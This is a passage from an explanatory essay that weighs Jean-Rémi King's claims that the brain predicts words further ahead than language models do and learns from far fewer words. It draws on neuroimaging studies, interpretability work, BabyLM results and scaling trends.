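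Each fMRI image in the 2023 study covered about four words, and the blood response blurred them further. Some of what looked like anticipation could therefore have been a response to words people had already heard. Azizpour and colleagues suggest that fMRI may detect expectations about the general meaning of a passage, while MEG and electrodes mainly detect the processing of individual words. This possibility is more favorable to King, but it makes his claim harder to test, because fMRI is too slow to show whether the expectation came before the words.

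In another analysis, Azizpour and colleagues fitted a regression to brain activity 300 milliseconds after a word began. The regression could predict activity from shortly before the word but no earlier, which they took as evidence that the brain had not activated the word in advance. eLife published the paper in April 2026 with an assessment that called the evidence "incomplete", and a reviewer objected that the brain might store a prediction in a different form from a word it has heard. Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues, including King, found in *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain* (2025) that the neural pattern for a given feature of speech keeps changing over time, which supports the reviewer's objection.

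But this objection does not affect the finding that future words did not help. The researchers fitted a new regression at every moment there, so a prediction could have taken any form that a linear formula can capture. The finding is the best evidence against the 2023 interpretation, although the MEG part used data from three people, and Schönmann and colleagues used the same recordings.

### Do models look only one word ahead?

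King's comparison also depends on what language models do, and a model trained to predict the next word can still plan ahead. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), examined the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote rhyming couplets. The first line of one couplet ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations represented "rabbit", and the line ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line leading up to "green".

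This is stronger evidence of looking ahead than anyone has from brain scores, because the researchers changed the model's plan and saw its words change. It counts against the 2023 paper's suggestion that current models, unlike the brain, are limited to predicting words. It doesn't show that models anticipate as well as people when someone else is choosing the words, since a writer can decide how a line will end but a listener has to guess. It also doesn't affect King's view that next-word training is inefficient. The forecast score measured what one layer of GPT-2 lacked, and GPT-2 is now very old. The gain may have shrunk, so someone should repeat the analysis with a current model.

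If people benefit from predicting further ahead, models might benefit from being trained to do the same. Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta tried a simple version of this in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), training models to predict several upcoming word pieces at once. Their model with 13 billion parameters solved 12% more problems on one programming test and 17% more on another than a comparable next-word model, but small models did not benefit. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained its V3 model to predict one word piece beyond the next.

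King told The Decoder in March 2025 that models of this kind don't "scale particularly well". Gloeckle and colleagues found the opposite when models predicted a few word pieces ahead: larger models gained more. King's claim is stronger for longer distances. He said that generating a whole paragraph or page at once was still extremely hard, and four word pieces hold much less than a whole idea.

Predicting latent representations is closer to what King has in mind, and it already works for sound, as in wav2vec 2.0, and for images. There is less evidence for text. In *Large Concept Models* (2024), Barrault and colleagues at Meta trained a model to predict an encoding of the whole next sentence, and it summarised texts in many languages better than some word-by-word models of similar size. King's retrained GPT-2 had a higher brain score, but the 2023 paper did not show that it was better at language,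 and called for larger models and proper benchmarks.

King's group has not built such architectures. He told The Decoder that it had decided to "take a step back" from inventing them because many AI teams were already working on the problem and a neuroscience laboratory was unlikely to make the breakthrough. That division of labour is sensible, but it leaves others to test whether his idea makes better models.

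### Same words, different expectations

Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, asks for experiments that can establish causes. An experiment to test King's claim should change what people expect without changing what they hear, because the rival explanations all depend on the words.

Suppose volunteers listen to short stories about someone searching for a lost object, which turns up either in a kitchen or on a boat. A high or low tone before each story signals the location correctly four times out of five. Halfway through the experiment, the researchers swap the meanings of the two tones. Each story has both endings, phrased in many different ways ("beside the stove", "under the sink"), and its recordings are identical until the ending begins. Listeners can therefore predict where the object will turn up, but not the words that will describe it.

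The researchers would use MEG to look for a difference in brain activity before the ending. They would fit a formula on some stories and test it on others with the tones reversed. People would hear the same words in both conditions, so neither dependencies between words nor generally useful features of the words could produce a difference. If King is right, the difference should appear several words before the ending, and earlier in frontal regions than in temporal ones. Predictive coding would also require a larger response when the tone had been wrong.

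If MEG showed no difference even though the volunteers could say which ending they expected, MEG would be missing expectations that people have, and the negative result from Azizpour and colleagues would be much weaker evidence. A positive result would have a weakness too, because a warning tone encourages people to guess deliberately. The researchers could repeat the experiment with two narrators, one of whom usually ends stories in kitchens, and let the volunteers learn this for themselves.

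The researchers could give a language model the same test by replacing the tones with two arbitrary symbols, explaining them in the prompt, and checking whether the model's activations distinguish kitchens from boats before the ending. They could then vary the number of words between the first clue and the ending to measure how far ahead the expectation appears in people and in the model.

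## What children's learning shows, and whether the brain can guide AI

King's main reason for doubting that people learn by predicting the next word is that children learn language from vastly fewer words than language models need. He told Wilson that next-word prediction can't be how people learn, because nobody hears enough words for it to work. He concludes that the brain uses some principle that AI lacks. On StarTalk, he called the architecture or training principle of today's AI "really, really mediocre".

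The inference about next-word prediction is the weak point, because how much data a learner needs also depends on its architecture, what it starts with and what else it perceives. A gap in data shows that learners differ without identifying the cause. King's own explanation has changed. In 2022, in Popular Science's *Meta wants to improve its AI by studying human brains*, he said that predicting the future from the past was "probably something akin" to what the brain tries to do, and he credited children's efficiency to the brain's architecture. A year later he blamed the next-word prediction objective. In March 2025 he gave The Decoder the safest of the three explanations, that both the architectures and the methods for training them were inefficient.

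### Counting the words

King uses an average of 13,000 words a day, based on the few studies he could find, and stresses that the number varies a great deal between people. That makes 4.7 million words a year, or about 50 books, and 47 million in ten years.

Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain* (Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues, 2025). At three quarters of a word per token, a common rule of thumb for English, that is 11.7 trillion words, about 250,000 times what King's listener hears in ten years. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot reported using almost as many tokens, 15.5 trillion, for its Kimi K2 model.

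King's figure for children is less reliable. He often says that they learn to speak from "a few million words", but at 13,000 words a day a child hears that many in roughly a year, and one-year-olds say very little. A child of three or four has heard 14 to 19 million. The Decoder's *Meta's AI team searches for the secret trick of human intelligence* gives the figure as a few million sentences, which is more plausible. The slip doesn't weaken his argument, because the 250,000-fold gap already allows for ten years of listening.

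More importantly, Llama 3.1 learned many things besides a child's language, including programming, several languages and many facts. Meta chose how much text to use, so the gap doesn't measure how much a model needs to learn a language.

### What must be innate?

Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition have long argued that children hear too little language to work out grammar from exposure alone, so some of it must be innate. King agrees with the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi that language models refute the strongest form of this argument, which says that no learner could get grammar from statistics. But the models needed an amount of text that nobody had imagined giving to an algorithm. How a learner can do it with as little language as a child hears is still a mystery, and King thinks Chomsky's line of thought "remains extremely relevant" to it.

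This position is sensible, and it turns a dispute about what is possible into one about quantities. King goes a little further on StarTalk, where he argues that the human genome must provide some structure for language, because no other species learns so many concepts and combines them into new sentences. This difference between species shows that genes matter, but not that they encode grammar. A better memory for sequences, an urge to babble or an interest in what other people mean could also explain why children learn language and chimpanzees don't.

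*Simulated Language Acquisition in a Biologically Realistic Model of the Brain* (2025) gives some idea of how little data a specially designed learner might need. Its simulated network needed about ten sentences per word to learn a small vocabulary and tell nouns from verbs. The sentences had only two words each, so the task was much simpler than learning English. The number of sentences it needed also grew in proportion to its vocabulary, whereas children learn words faster as they go, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026).

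### Evolution and the other senses

People often reply to King that children have a head start because evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and that a fair comparison would count this as training too.

But evolution can't have handed down anything like a trained model. The human genome has about three billion letters, which can hold at most 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 takes up about 16 gigabytes. Genes can pass on a wiring plan and some rules for learning, which are the sort of thing King says AI is missing. So this reply explains where the principle came from, but we would still need to find it. It does make "mediocre" seem harsh, since a model has to get from training both what humans inherit through evolution and what they learn in childhood.

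The other senses are a more serious rival explanation. A child hears "ball" while seeing, holding and throwing one, and so receives far more information than the words alone provide. King told The Decoder that researchers disagree about how much this matters, but that he thinks language can develop fairly independently of sight and hearing. He pointed out that people blind from birth do as well as sighted people on tests of reasoning. He said the same of deaf people, though deafness can affect how language develops. Yet he sees promise in training models on images and video, because companies are running out of new text.

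Blind children learn to talk without hearing thousands of times more words than other children, which is good evidence that sight does not explain the gap. But a blind child can still touch a ball, ask for it and find out whether asking worked. No child learns from words alone, as a text model does. King is probably right about sight, but his examples leave open how much children gain from acting on the world and getting responses.

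### Training models on child-sized text

A more direct test of King's argument is to train a model on about as many words as a child hears. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, allows entrants 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. At King's rate, a child would take 21 years to hear 100 million words and two years to hear 10 million. On the organisers' tests of grammar and understanding of short texts, the first round's winning models outscored models trained on trillions of words. The best entry in 2024 combined next-word prediction with filling in hidden words.

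These results weaken King's claim that people don't hear enough words for prediction to work, because a model with no built-in grammar can learn a good deal of grammar by guessing words in a human amount of text. But they also partly support him, since the winners did not rely on next-word prediction alone, and the small models still fell short of people on many tests. As for the other senses, none of the 2024 entries that learned from images as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models. That may only mean nobody yet knows how to combine images and text well.

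The organisers also found that entries using more computing tended to do better, which suggests that a learner can partly make up for a shortage of words by doing more computing on each one. The brain may do the same. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith guessed that 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to match it, with an uncertainty of about a hundredfold either way. Ten years at that rate is 3 × 10²³ operations, or nearly 7 × 10¹⁵ for each of King's 47 million words. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, or about 3 × 10¹² per word. On these very rough numbers, a child's brain does some 2,000 times as much computing per word as Llama did in training, though much of it is used for seeing, moving and everything else a child does.

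High brain scores do not seem to require enormous amounts of text either. In a 2024 paper, Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The model trained on 100 million words predicted people's fMRI responses to sentences almost as well as any. The speech model King's team trained had needed only about 600 hours of recordings, or roughly a year of listening.

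This is awkward for King, who treats both models' resemblance to the brain and the amount of data they need as clues to how people learn. If the resemblance is nearly complete after 100 million words, then either what models learn from the trillions of words that follow has little to do with language, or brain scores are too crude to measure what those words add. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because Feghhi and colleagues found simple features behind many brain scores.

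### Recording from children

King told StarTalk that comparing AI only with adults was frustrating, because it leaves out learning. Evanson and colleagues, including King, therefore worked with 46 epilepsy patients, aged 2 to 46, who had electrodes in their brains. The patients listened to *The Little Prince* in French for an average of 40 minutes. The researchers then tried to use the brain recordings to decode features of the speech sounds, such as whether a sound was nasal, and of the words, such as how common a word was or whether it was a noun.

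They could decode the sounds about equally well at every age, but the words significantly less well in children aged two to five than in older children or adults. In the youngest group, they detected responses to language in the upper temporal lobe but not in the frontal and parietal regions that respond to it at older ages. *Language development in the brain*, from MIT's McGovern Institute, similarly reports that the left side of the brain already handles language by age four, while the language network keeps changing into adolescence.

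Evanson and colleagues next compared the recordings with Llama 3.1 before and after training. Training improved the model's match to the recordings more for the older groups than for the youngest, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned representations that appear only in more mature brains. They describe this as a developmental path that the model and the brain partly share.

That goes further than the data. The researchers tested an untrained Llama and a fully trained one, but no stages in between, so they did not follow the model's development. The simple word features showed the same difference between age groups, which may mean only that word-level activity of any kind is harder to detect in small children. A two-year-old may also not follow *The Little Prince*. A better test would use versions of a model saved throughout its training and check whether the early ones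 match younger children best. Even then, researchers would learn what the brain represents at each age, but not how it learns those representations from so few words.

### Was King right about scaling?

King drew a broader lesson from the data gap, telling The Decoder in March 2025 that it was "obvious that scaling alone isn't sufficient" and that AI was "missing something fundamental". He said that bigger models were better, but not at a sustainable pace, and that no conceptual breakthrough since 2017 had matched the transformer. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) raised similar doubts, observing that GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, the largest training runs its author knew of, did not seem much better than models that had used far less computing.

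Yet progress had already sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score on Epoch's capabilities index rose almost twice as fast as before. Around then, companies turned to models that reason step by step and to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, though Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

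King was right that size alone would not be enough. But companies found large improvements without first discovering how children learn, and models are still getting better at next-word prediction. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed how well 13 OpenAI models predicted a fixed sample of the company's code. They found that prediction error had fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it had from 2022 to 2025.

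None of this shows that models now need fewer words, so King's complaint about data still stands after nearly two years of rapid progress. Compute efficiency is how few operations a learner needs to reach a given ability, while King's argument is about data efficiency, or how few words it needs. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* shows how much the two can differ. In small training runs, improvements in training text between 2019 and 2025 made models 12 times as compute-efficient, while improvements in the models themselves made them 3.7 times as efficient. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many algorithms help more in large runs than in small ones, so the second number may be too low. Companies get better text largely by choosing from a huge supply, which a child can't do.

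### Can the brain guide AI?

In April 2022, King and his colleagues wrote on Meta AI's website that "neuroscience will guide the development of more intelligent AI". That autumn, 27 researchers made a similar appeal in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022), including Yann LeCun, who founded King's laboratory at Meta, and Konrad Kording, who later criticized TRIBE v2. By March 2025, King thought a neuroscience laboratory was unlikely to produce the next great AI architecture. But in 2026 he still pointed out to IBM that people learn to speak with "a 1.3 kg organ running on 20 watts".

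These views are compatible because the brain proves that a much more efficient learner is possible but does not show how to build one. David Sussillo, a neuroscientist who signed the 2022 appeal and has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta, discussed the same problem in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026). The magazine wrote in its summary that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still have secrets to offer AI in the long term. King has come to a similar view.

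The brain's 20 watts are impressive, but using little energy is a separate matter from learning from a few million words. Over ten years, 20 watts add up to about 1,750 kilowatt-hours. Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million hours on chips rated at 700 watts, which comes to about 12,000 times as much energy. The comparison is a little unfair, because every child has to learn from scratch, whereas millions of people can use one trained model. *How neuromorphic computing could improve AI* (2026), published in The Transmitter, discusses chips that engineers are developing to save energy by imitating the brain's circuits. But such a chip could run the same training on the same 15 trillion tokens, so it would save energy without bringing models any closer to learning from as few words as a child does.

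In work published in 2025, Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Mariya Toneva further trained three families of speech models to predict the fMRI responses of people listening to stories. The models then matched new recordings better in brain regions that process meaning, and did better on a range of speech tasks. Moussa and Toneva later found that, after this training, predicting a new person's responses took about a fifth as much fMRI data.

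This is the best evidence so far that brain recordings can improve a model. However, speech models start out weak on meaning, and text might supply much of what they lack. Brain recordings are also scarce. All the recordings gathered for TRIBE v2 would cover about nine million words at the pace of an audiobook. That may be enough to slightly adjust a model that has already learned a language, but it cannot replace the text used for training.

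King's hope would look much stronger if an idea from neuroscience reduced the number of words a model needs. Researchers could use BabyLM to test this. They would train some models to predict only the next word and others to also predict an encoding of later words, as King's team did with GPT-2, giving all of them the same 10 million words and the same amount of computing. They would then give the next-word models more text until those models caught up. If that took 20 million words, the new objective would have halved the data requirement, which would be useful but small compared with a 250,000-fold gap. If it took a billion, the objective would have cut the requirement 100-fold, and King would have found a large part of what is missing.
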